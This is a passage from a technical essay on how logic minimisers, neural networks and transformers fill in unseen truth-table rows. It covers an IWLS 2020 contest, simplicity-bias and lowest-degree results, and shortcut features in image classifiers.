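The argument proves that the coverage grows, but not that the new outputs are correct. To prove they are correct, the paper has to assume that each test row differs from a known row in one bit and has the same answer. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) shows why a learner needs some such assumption. If every possible function is equally likely, the known rows provide no information about the others. In the digit table, half of the 64 completions output 1 for the number 11 and half output 0. A learner can do better than chance only if it favours some functions and those functions are more likely. Chernowitz analyses a preference for simple functions, but assumes that this preference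 is correct.

The paper's method trains a neural network, trains a random forest to imitate each of the network's units, and converts the forests into gates. The experiments compare this with translating the network's multiplications and additions directly into gates. They use medical records to predict whether patients with gastrointestinal bleeding need immediate hospital treatment and how long veterans with HIV survive. Each task had two networks, and each network was tested at two levels of numerical precision, which made eight comparisons.

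The forest circuits were more accurate in six of them. In the best case, accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, matching the original network. In the worst of the six, the forest circuit reached only 38%, compared with 76% for the network and 33% for guessing. The forest circuit was larger in four of the six cases, once by a factor of eleven, so the gains didn't come from using fewer gates. The paper also never compares the same circuit with and without the ignored variables, so these results only weakly support its argument.

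### A contest scored on hidden rows

Satrajit Chatterjee of Google and Alan Mishchenko of Berkeley organised a more direct test in 2020, as a contest at the International Workshop on Logic and Synthesis. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes the ten entries. For each of 100 true-or-false functions, the teams received 12,800 randomly chosen truth-table rows and had to submit a circuit with at most 5,000 AND gates, not counting inverters. The score was the average accuracy on another 6,400 hidden rows per function. Guessing scores 50% on a function with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

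Fifty of the functions were arithmetic, such as the top bit of a product or the middle bit of a square root, with numbers of up to 256 bits. Another thirty came mainly from logic benchmarks and a Java processor design, and included parity, which is 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. For the last twenty, the circuit had to distinguish between two groups of handwritten digits or small photographs. Even the smallest adder, for two 16-bit numbers, has a truth table with 2³² rows, and the teams saw about one in 335,000 of them.

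The table shows the four most accurate entries and the two least accurate:

| Team | Accuracy on hidden rows | Average gates | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.69% | 2,518 | Espresso, random forests, networks of lookup tables, matching known functions |
| 7 | 87.50% | 1,168 | decision trees, combinations of many trees, matching known functions |
| 8 | 87.32% | 1,294 | decision trees, random forests, small neural networks |
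| 3 | 87.25% | 1,550 | votes among three models, mostly decision trees |
| 10 | 80.25% | 140 | one shallow decision tree per function |
| 6 | 62.40% | 356 | networks of lookup tables |

Most teams tried several methods on each function and kept the best result. Team 1 won, and its members credit most of their success to recognising adders, multipliers and square roots, rather than to minimisation or learning. They did this by sorting the input patterns and noticing that the bits of each number were in order. Team 7 also compared the rows with a list of standard functions, and identified 25 of 40 arithmetic functions almost perfectly. The organisers had tried to discourage this. Because teams recognised functions this way, the top scores are a poor measure of how well small circuits predict missing rows.

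Team 8 benefited by accident from the order of the inputs. When its decision tree had no good reason to prefer one bit, the program chose the last, which in the adder tasks was the highest bit of one of the numbers. Its accuracy on the second-highest bit of a sum was above 90%. The method's accuracy fell to 59% when Team 1 shuffled the order of the inputs for the 16-bit adder.

### Matching every known row

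Espresso, the minimiser that Intel probably used for the Pentium, matches every known row and treats missing rows as don't-cares. Team 1 compared it with random forests, which may get some known rows wrong, and found that the forests generally did better on new rows. Rai and colleagues give no average score for Espresso alone, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Team 3 published a fuller comparison of its own methods, averaged over all 100 functions:

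| Method | Accuracy on training rows | Accuracy on hidden rows | Average gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables with random connections | 98.37% | 72.68% | 64,004 |
| Neural network converted to gates | 82.64% | 80.90% | 10,981 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 90.41% | 80.15% | 304 |
| Decision tree with combined inputs | 92.47% | 85.23% | 241 |

The lookup tables fitted the training rows best but predicted the hidden rows worst. They also used by far the most gates, so the poor predictions could be due to their size rather than their close fit. The last method improves an ordinary tree by finding pairs of bits that the tree tests together. It combines each pair with a function such as XOR and adds the result as a new input for the next tree. This made the trees fit the training rows better, predict the hidden rows better and use fewer gates.

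Later work shows that a circuit can match every known row and still predict well. In *Accuracy recovery*, Costamagna and De Micheli (2023) call the missing rows "don't knows", which is close to Turpin's term, but they want the tool to infer the right outputs. Their method builds an approximate circuit, then uses it to construct one that matches all the known rows. On handwritten digits sorted into two groups, it reached 95.73% accuracy on new images, against 92.76% for the best earlier method that tolerated errors. Exact matching is safer in most of the contest's tasks than in ordinary machine learning, because a circuit generated the rows and they contain no mistakes for the new circuit to copy.

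Hu and Cai (2024), in *OPTDTALS*, instead accepted more errors to get smaller circuits. For each contest function, they searched for the most accurate decision tree of a limited depth. Their circuits averaged 128 gates and 83.25% accuracy on the hidden rows. Team 2's method used 335 gates and reached 81.94% when Hu and Cai ran it, but it had scored 85.95% in the contest. That difference between runs is larger than the accuracy improvement they report. The shallow trees did better on photographs but worse on comparing two numbers (93% against 98%).

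### Why Espresso fails on parity

According to Team 8, Espresso and decision trees share the weakness of relying on similar rows having the same output. In the team's experiments, neither could learn parity correctly even from 90% of the truth table.

When a single row of four-bit parity is missing, Espresso gives that row the wrong output, whether the right one is 0 or 1. If the missing row is 0000, the right output is 0, but the four rows that differ from it in one bit all require a 1. Espresso builds circuits as an OR of ANDs, and the AND for 0001 gets smaller if it ignores the last bit. It then covers 0000 as well and gives it a 1. If the missing row should be a 1, the rows that differ from it in one bit all require a 0, so no AND can extend to it and it gets a 0.

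With XOR gates, the correct function takes only three gates, and changing its output for 0000 would take more. Whether the smallest circuit fills in that row correctly therefore depends on how size is measured.

After the contest, Team 1 found the same contrast in an experiment with decision diagrams, which are decision trees that store identical branches only once. Parity is simple in this form because a diagram needs at most two nodes for each input bit. The team merged branches that the known rows did not distinguish, and learned parity of 24 bits from 6,400 rows, about one in 2,600 of the possible rows.

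The same freedom caused errors when the team tried to learn the sum of four numbers. Merging two branches whenever the known rows allowed it gave 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Requiring each merge to save enough nodes raised accuracy to about 90%. The team attributes the failures mainly to wrong merges that were consistent with all the known rows. Its members continued this work in *Logic Synthesis for Generalization and Learning Addition* (Miyasaka, Zhang and colleagues).

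### When a small circuit has to be right

A counting argument explains why a small enough circuit should predict well under any of these measures. In a circuit with 32 inputs and 100 AND gates, each gate takes two signals, and each signal is one of at most 132 wires, inverted or not. There are therefore at most 264² choices per gate, and fewer than 2¹⁶²⁰ circuits in total. A circuit that is wrong on at least a tenth of all rows matches 12,800 random rows with probability at most 0.9¹²⁸⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁹⁴⁵. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of any such circuit matching all the sampled rows is less than 2⁻³⁰⁰. If a tool finds a 100-gate circuit that fits all 12,800 rows, it is almost certainly right on more than 90% of the table.

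There are up to about 2¹³³⁰⁰⁰ circuits with 5,000 gates, far too many for 12,800 rows to rule out the bad ones, so the contest's size limit did not by itself guarantee accuracy on other inputs.

The argument also requires the new rows to come from the same source as the known ones. In the contest they did, because the organisers drew both at random. Chang and colleagues, however, tested SWEDE's multiplier on constants outside its workload. The two accuracies, 29% and nearly 89%, aren't directly comparable, since the multiplier had to get every bit of a product right and a contest circuit had only one output. But recording more conversions with the same six constants could not have ensured correct products for a seventh.

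None of these experiments shows how well the smallest possible circuit predicts, because the tools rarely find it. *Simplifier* (2025), a paper on a tool for reducing circuits, describes finding provably minimal circuits as hopeless for functions with hundreds of inputs. Tools can miss the minimum by a wide margin. Chang and colleagues built new circuits using only 128 random patterns from an error-correction circuit, and the best had 828 gates. When SWEDE started from the original circuit instead, it needed only 284 gates for 128 patterns.

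*Boolformer* takes another approach, using a network that writes a formula from 30 to 300 rows, some of which contain errors. The functions have up to 120 inputs, of which at most six matter. On real classification tasks, the network's formulas were competitive with random forests. Its designers built in a preference for simple formulas by training it on artificial examples that favoured them.

Training can also produce a small circuit without such a preference for few gates. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), a network that started with more units than it needed learned a multiplier. The circuit extracted from it had nine gates, one more than the minimum of eight found by an exact search. The training procedure did not count gates, although it restricted the network's weights in other ways.

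## Neural networks completing a truth table

Ordinary training, unlike logic minimisation, has no stated criterion that would show which completion of a truth table a neural network will produce. Researchers therefore train networks on part of a table and look at their outputs for the rest.

The truth table of a seven-bit function has 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Fixing 64 of the rows leaves 2⁶⁴ completions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, all of which match the fixed rows. A completion picked at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 rows.

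### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) begins with untrained networks that had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The researchers set the weights at random, recorded the output for all 128 rows of the truth table, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

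Some functions came up again and again among the ten billion random networks. If every function were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different ones. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one, presumably a constant, should appear about once in 89 networks. Extrapolating this formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and the least likely, but the sample can confirm only the first ten or so orders of magnitude.

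The common functions were also simple, by a stated measure. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's 128 outputs, but no procedure can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, which comes from the same idea as file compression. It is low for a string that keeps repeating earlier pieces, such as 128 zeros, and high for a string of coin tosses. The probability of a function then has an upper limit:

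P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the share of random networks that compute the function f, and K(f) is the complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The limit halves each time K(f) rises by 1/a.

The bound holds because someone who knew the network could list the functions by frequency and give the shortest codes to the most common, as Morse code does with letters. A function with probability P then needs a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. If the network itself is easy to describe, this code is nearly a full description of the function, so a function with no short description must be rare.

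The argument applies only when many different settings of the weights give the same function. It describes the form a bias must take if a network has one, but it does not prove that a bias exists. Sampling showed that this network had one. The bound also sets no lower limit on how often a function appears, so a simple function can still be rare.

Valle Pérez and colleagues checked several other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function, which is close to what a logic minimiser reduces. A function's probability correlated with all of them. The measures are sensitive to different regularities, but they also correlate with each other, so this experiment can't show which best describes the network.

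### Training on half of the table

A trained network might still behave differently from a random one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors on those rows, then tested them on the other 64. For each target function, they repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

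The researchers varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions because earlier work had left open whether some other property made the networks predict well. Their networks had ten layers, and each unit passed its sum through tanh, an S-shaped activation function. With tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They compared a standard deviation setting of 1, which gives a strong bias, with a setting of 8, which gives a weaker one.

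On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the open rows than the others. Their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly. A learner that picked completions at random stayed at chance at every level of complexity. When they were wrong, the strongly biased networks usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the others usually settled on a more complex one.

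Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. The researchers measured roughly this at the setting of 1.

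A slightly weaker bias toward simplicity makes complex functions more likely as a group. Suppose the probability of a function of complexity K is proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead. A single function of complexity 20 is then 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, times as likely as a single function of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they are about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Training then usually finds one of the many complex functions that happen to fit the known rows.

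In a test with 100 known rows, discarding every function above a complexity cap had a similar effect to the gate limit in the logic contest. If the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the known rows. The best cap equaled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly changed the strongly biased network, which rarely chose the more complex functions anyway.

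Mingard and colleagues also predicted the results of training without training any networks. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would match all the known rows. The predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks, for both settings and for targets of different complexity.

This suggests that most of the preference comes from the network's architecture and starting weights, which determine how common each function is before training. How training changes the weights seems to matter less, at least for tables this small. The researchers say training itself may add further biases, which they think probably explain much of the recent progress of large models.

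Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also made more errors on new images when their starting weights were more widely spread or when they had more layers. These networks had too many possible inputs for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the predictions as they had for seven bits, so the evidence that the same mechanism is at work is less direct.

### A different activation function gives a different completion

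Changing the starting weights had almost no effect on the bias of networks that used the ReLU, a common activation function that outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function instead. They represented it as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with this line fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the line to improve predictions on data the network had not trained on.

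For image classification, the search found no activation function much better than a ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smoothed version that many engineers already use. On several other kinds of task, it found irregular or wavy activation functions that did better, and networks using them learned more complex functions. Complexity here means how much the output rises and falls along a straight line between two data points, not Lempel-Ziv complexity.

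The tasks most like truth tables were arithmetic tables. In one, the network had to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 27. The full table has 27 × 27 = 729 entries, and the network trained on only some of them. ReLU networks often fit those entries long before they got the rest right, and some never did. With a learned activation function, training reached the right answers about ten times faster. The function looked like a sine wave, which suits a sum that starts again from 0 after 26.

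Across 22 tasks of this kind, a single learned activation function gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLUs. Teney and colleagues had tuned it on the same 22 tasks, so this is not a fair test of how it would do on new ones, although functions tuned on one task often helped on others. The networks filled in the missing entries differently even though the known entries and the method of training the weights were the same. Any prediction about unspecified inputs therefore has to account for the activation function.

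### Removing a whole region

When the missing rows are scattered at random, about half of the rows one bit away from a missing row are known. An off-distribution input usually has no such known neighbours, because the training data leave out a whole kind of input. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied this case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), an extended version of a 2023 paper. They trained networks on every row in one part of a truth table and tested them on the rest.

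It is convenient here to write each bit as +1 or −1. The product x₁x₂ is then +1 if the two bits are equal and −1 if they differ, which makes it the parity of the two bits. Every function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different inputs, each product with its own coefficient. The function's degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3.

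Abbe and colleagues predict that a network will learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the seen rows. If several tie, they predict the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients for the longest products, then for the next longest, and so on, which always leaves exactly one polynomial.

Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₂ is always +1 in training. Then x₁x₂ equals x₁ on every seen row, and x₁ has the lower degree. In a second example, training includes every combination except (−1, −1). At least one of the inputs is then +1, so (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the rule again replaces a product with single inputs:

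| x₁, x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Learned if x₂ is always +1 in training: x₁ | Learned if only (−1, −1) is missing: x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 1 | −1 (unseen, wrong) | −3 (unseen, wrong) |
| +1, −1 | −1 | 1 (unseen, wrong) | −1 (seen) |
| −1, +1 | −1 | −1 (seen) | −1 (seen) |
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 (seen) | 1 (seen) |

In the first example, the learned function is wrong on the entire unseen half of the table. A logic minimiser would make the same mistake by connecting the output directly to x₁, as SWEDE did when it dropped an input bit that never varied. In the second example, if +1 means "true", a minimiser limited to AND, OR and NOT gates would use a single AND gate and output −1 for the missing row. The polynomial gives −3, which is not the output of any seen row. An engineer who checked the output range would notice something odd in the second example but not in the first.

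The rule can also get a vote wrong. If the first two of three voters never both vote −1 in training, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the majority on the training inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃). When both vote −1 and the third votes +1, the polynomial gives +1, although the majority is −1.

### What the theorem assumes

Abbe and colleagues prove the rule for a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which the weights into the hidden units stay at their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. The proof assumes that the target depends on a fixed, small number of inputs, while the total number of inputs, d, grows without limit. It also assumes an unlimited number of hidden units, training data that includes every seen row, output weights that start at zero, and an activation function that meets a technical condition.

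Under these assumptions, the model needs larger output weights to represent longer products. Each hidden unit computes a sum of products, in which the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs is typically around 1/dᵏ, where d is the total number of inputs. To build a full-sized product from such small contributions, the model needs output weights whose squares add up to roughly dᵏ. Training from zero finds the solution with the smallest such sum, which favors shorter products. With 15 inputs, a single input requires a sum roughly 15 times smaller than a product of two inputs does, and this advantage grows with d.

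The ReLU doesn't meet the technical condition, and the rule holds only partly for models that use it, because they learn a product of three inputs about as easily as a product of four. In one experiment, the target was x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅, and x₀ was always +1 in training. The ReLU model reduced the first product to x₁x₂, as the rule predicts, but split the second equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. When x₀ is −1, these two halves cancel.

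There are also proofs for two kinds of linear network, in which every layer only adds and multiplies by weights. They cover only a linear target with one input that never changes. The network assigns that input's effect to a constant term instead, and does so more completely when its starting weights are smaller.

### Transformers on 15 inputs

None of these proofs covers transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so Abbe and colleagues ran experiments on them. They used 15 inputs, trained on all the seen rows and repeated each experiment ten times. For one target, x₁x₂ with (−1, −1) missing, the transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1.

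Another target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁, and training included only rows where x₁x₂x₃ = +1. On those rows, each product of two inputs equals the third input, so the rule predicts that the model will learn x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. The transformer learned almost exactly that function. On every unseen row, each product equals minus the third input, so the learned function has the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

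The third target was a sum of 15 products, one for each set of three neighbouring inputs on a circle. Its value stays the same if all the inputs move one place around the circle. Training left out only the rows in which the first three inputs were all −1. A learner that used the symmetry could have inferred the product of those three inputs from the other 14 products. The transformer instead replaced it with shorter products that add up to 7 on the missing rows, where the correct value is −1.

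When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for any change in output after shuffling the inputs, the transformer mostly recovered the missing product. The penalty covered every reordering of the inputs, not only moves around the circle, so it encouraged more symmetry than the target has, but the error still fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty worked because the researchers knew something about the target that the training rows did not determine.

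Ordinary networks with four hidden layers followed the rule less strictly. They learned a mixture of the original product and its lower-degree replacement. Abbe and colleagues call the original product's share of this mixture the leakage. If x₂ never changes in training and the leakage is α, the learned function is (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂, which equals (1 − 2α)x₁ on the unseen half. A moderate leakage therefore makes the wrong answers smaller, but their sign stays wrong unless the leakage exceeds one half. In the other example, the output for the missing row is −3 + 4α, so the leakage has to exceed three quarters for the sign to be right.

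The same preference helps to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. If a network learns the parity of 15 bits only from rows with at most six values of −1, a polynomial of degree 6 fits all those rows. Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound on this polynomial's average squared error. In this example the bound is about nine million, even though every correct output is 1 or −1. In their experiments, the true parity function made up a smaller share of what a network learned when the training problems were shorter.

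They also used the preference to train a network, starting with rows that contain few values of −1 and gradually adding the others so that the network could build up the long product in steps. Trained this way, the network learned the parity of 30 bits. The same network failed when trained on the rows in random order, even with 100,000 of them.

### Where the lowest-degree rule fails

The number of irrelevant inputs affects which function the transformer learns. When the target was the product of four inputs, one of them always +1, and there were no other inputs, the transformer almost recovered the true function. When a few irrelevant inputs were added, it learned the lower-degree function again. The theorem describes what happens when irrelevant inputs greatly outnumber relevant ones, so it does not cover the smaller case.

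The transformer's design also affects leakage. In language models, each position can usually use only the positions before it. Abbe and colleagues built a transformer with this restriction but without the usual signals that mark each position, and trained it on products of two inputs out of 16, with one of the two always +1. The leakage was at most 0.15 in six of the eight arrangements, but 0.55 and 0.47 in the other two. These two used the same pairs of inputs as two of the other six and differed from them only in which input was fixed. Restoring the position signals reduced the leakage to 0.17 or less.

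The rule can also fail when inputs take more than two values, as Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, discovered. They let each input be −1, 0 or 1 and trained a transformer on x₁x₂, using only rows in which x₁ or x₂ was 1. The lowest-degree polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as before. The transformer instead came close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

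which has degree 4. Working out its value for each unseen row gives the following:

| x₁, x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Lowest degree: x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In every row of the full table, the learned function is the smaller of the two inputs. This fits the training data because one input was always 1, the largest possible value, so the product and the smaller input both equalled the other input. The function is complicated to write as a polynomial but simple to state in words. When the inputs are only +1 and −1, it is the AND gate that a logic minimiser would use.

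The result depended on the transformer's training. With a learning rate a tenth as large, its coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though they did not seem to be approaching those of the lowest-degree function. The rule sometimes holds on such data. When the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1, a transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁, even though each input could take five values.

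Random features models were also unreliable. On the same constant target, a model with the activation function (1 + x)² learned roughly 0.4x₁ + 0.6, while one with an S-shaped activation learned almost exactly 1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the rule does hold for random features models if the possible input values are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, the simplest case being +1 and −1. They also prove it for ordinary numbers if the random weights are extremely small. The rule's success on true-or-false inputs therefore seems to depend partly on how those inputs are written as numbers.

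### An AND of 20 bits with five that never change

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a counterexample that uses only ordinary bits. The target was the AND of 20 bits, now written as 0 and 1, so the output was 1 only if every bit was 1. Half of the training examples were all ones. The other half had a single 0, always among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were 1 in every example.

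The test put the single 0 among the last five bits instead. A logic minimiser that treated all unseen rows as don't-cares would leave those five bits out, because the AND of the first 15 fits every training example and takes 14 two-input gates instead of 19. The lowest-degree polynomial also ignores the five bits. It counts the ones among the first 15 bits and subtracts 14, which gives 1 if they are all ones and 0 if one of them is 0. The circuit and the polynomial would both output 1 for every test example and get half of them right.

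The transformer got all of them right. It used five bits that had made no difference in training, and it used them correctly.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with a measure of simplicity designed for transformers. They wrote a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. A single line can compute the AND by searching all the bits for a 0. A transformer compares many positions at once, so searching 20 positions is no harder than searching 15, and leaving out the last five would take an extra condition. By circuit size, leaving them out is simpler, because each additional bit needs another gate. Zhou and colleagues note that the result does not hold for ordinary layered networks, which have separate weights for every input.

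The perfect score depended on which function the researchers intended. If they had intended the AND of the first 15 bits, the training examples would have been the same, and the transformer would presumably have learned the same function. It would then have been wrong on every test example with a 0 among the last five bits.

In their 2024 version, Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case because all 20 inputs are relevant. In their own experiments, the lowest-degree rule returned once they added irrelevant inputs. But those experiments used parity and a transformer that reads all its inputs at once, whereas Zhou and colleagues used AND and a transformer that reads from left to right. Abbe and colleagues also trained on every seen row, while the AND test had only 16 different training examples. Repeating the AND test with irrelevant inputs would settle the question more directly.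 The two groups don't see their results as contradictory, and Samy Bengio is an author of both papers.

### Rival measures of simplicity

The simplicity measures in these experiments are hard to tell apart when the missing rows are scattered, because functions that are simple by one measure tend to be simple by the others. They are easier to distinguish when a whole region is missing. For x₁x₂ with x₂ always +1, choosing the smallest circuit or the lowest degree gives x₁, which transformers usually learn. For the AND of 20 bits, both choices give the wrong function. With inputs of −1, 0 and 1, choosing the lowest degree fails, but "the smaller of the two" is easy to describe.

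Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. They tested this mainly on problems longer than any in training. Counting from one number to another has a short program, and a transformer that had learned to do it in sequences of up to 60 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 150. Transformers that had learned to copy up to 40 different symbols could copy 50, but they failed when the symbols repeated, which makes the program much harder to write.

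Parity has no short program of this kind, and transformers did no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training. A short program became possible when the researchers had the transformer write down a running result after each 1. All the models trained on up to 40 bits in this format solved 50-bit problems.

This measure has weaknesses. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably impractical, so the researchers usually judged by whether they could write a short one themselves. They also chose RASP-L's operations based partly on what transformers seem able to learn, which makes the measure's successes less surprising. They admit that they cannot predict which training data would rule out the wrong programs.

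"Lowest degree" can mean different things in different models. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for simplified versions of the transformer. Each version has its own set of basic functions, and training finds the combination of lowest degree in terms of that set. The set depends on whether each position is labelled with its own number or by its distance from other positions. Two models can therefore both follow a lowest-degree rule and fit the same rows, yet complete the table differently.

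Chen and colleagues also point out that a few examples from the missing region can change which functions are possible. A model trained only on three-digit sums may learn to ignore further digits, but a handful of five-digit sums in the training data makes that impossible.

Users of a logic minimiser can look up whether it minimises gates, area or delay, which helps them predict how it will use the don't-cares. Saying that a trained network will learn the simplest function doesn't help predict its behaviour until someone finds a measure of simplicity that fits the network, its activation function, its input representation and its training. The lowest-degree rule worked for several models on true-or-false inputs, but it failed with a third input value or five constant bits.

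## Image classifiers and a game agent given two rules that agree in training

When x₂ was always +1 in training, x₁ and x₁x₂ gave the same answers, so a network could not learn from the data which was intended. The same problem arises in photographs and video games when two features always appear together. Researchers can train a network on such data deliberately, then test it on inputs where the features appear separately to see which one it was using.

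### A digit stacked on a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pairs of small pictures into single images. One half was a handwritten digit and the other a colour photograph. Every image in the first class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the second combined a 1 with a truck. A network could therefore learn the classes from the digit, the photograph or both:

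| Digit | Photograph | Class in training | Class by the digit | Class by the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | first | first | first |
| 1 | truck | second | second | second |
| 0 | truck | never occurs | first | second |
| 1 | car | never occurs | second | first |

Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 such images classified new ones almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the digit half of each image with one chosen at random and kept the class that matched the photograph. A network that used the photographs would still have done well, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone.

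The main results are ranking scores, where 1 means the network's outputs separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the digits reduced the score from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54 across all four networks and three choices of digits and objects. Scrambling the photographs left the score at 1.00 and hardly changed the networks' outputs, so a network was just as confident about a 0 with a truck as about a 0 with a car. The paper also lists accuracies of 49% to 50% in a column labelled as results with scrambled photographs, but its text contradicts that label, so they are probably for scrambled digits.

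If each half of the image were a single bit, both rules would take one wire and no gates, so a logic minimiser would not favour either. The networks' bias towards one rule must therefore come from the computation needed to extract that bit from the pixels.

### Counting straight cuts

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If the feature is a number that is negative in one class and positive in the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four pieces.

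Researchers generated examples consisting of 50 numbers. One number needed a single cut to separate the classes, while each of the other 49 needed four. Any one of the 50 was enough to determine the class. Several types of network used only the one-cut number, and one type still did so when the examples contained 249 of the harder numbers. When the researchers removed the one-cut number, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the harder ones, so they were capable of learning them.

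This measure depends only on the data, so the experiment could have proved it wrong. Shah and colleagues did not count cuts for the stacked images. They treated the digit as the simple half by analogy. That seems reasonable, since one straight cut through the space of pixel values separates nearly all handwritten 0s from 1s, and no such cut does the same for cars and trucks.

They also prove a version of the result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each example has d numbers, of which one needs a single cut to separate the classes, one has the classes in three bands, and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the one-cut number are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band number, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

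The networks relied on the easy feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the one-cut number was uninformative in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. A rule based on any one of the other numbers, which had seven bands, could always be right. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples. They had fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they had memorised many of the exceptions instead of using a feature that had none. None of the 180 combinations of training settings tried changed this.

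### Remedies that failed

Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks is a common way to reduce errors, but it helps only if the networks make different errors. When the researchers made the one-cut number uninformative in half of the examples, all the networks relied on it and misclassified the same examples. Groups of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

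Adversarial training alters the training images slightly, in ways designed to make the network misclassify them. On the stacked images, it raised the networks' accuracy under such attacks from about zero to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also tried other optimisers, four common activation functions, penalties on large weights, and starting weights up to ten times larger or smaller. None of these made a difference. The result for starting weights agrees with the earlier finding that they hardly affect ReLU networks. However, Shah and colleagues did not try activation functions tuned to the task, which had changed what networks learned from arithmetic tables. Starting from a network that already relied on a seven-band number helped somewhat. After further training, the network still used that number, though less than before, and had begun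 to use the easy one as well.

### When the preference sets in, and when it helps

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that the preference appears very early in training if the starting weights are small. Some hidden units grow quickly and line up with a few directions that depend only on the data, while the others stay too small to matter. A network with thousands of units then behaves like one with a handful. "Simple" here refers to the number of distinct directions the network uses, not the number of cuts.

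For data with an XOR pattern, the preference becomes stronger late in training, as the error approaches zero. The proof assumes that a four-unit network converges in a certain way, which the researchers checked only by experiment. They suggest that a network from the middle of training may adapt better to new tasks than a finished one, and their experiments on stacked digits and photographs support this.

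A preference for simple features can sometimes help. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of this preference in CLIP models, which match images with text. Models with a stronger preference did better on off-distribution images, while those with a weaker one better resisted attacks computed directly against them. Shah and colleagues had blamed simplicity bias for both kinds of failure, but in their datasets the simple feature was always the one the test disrupted.

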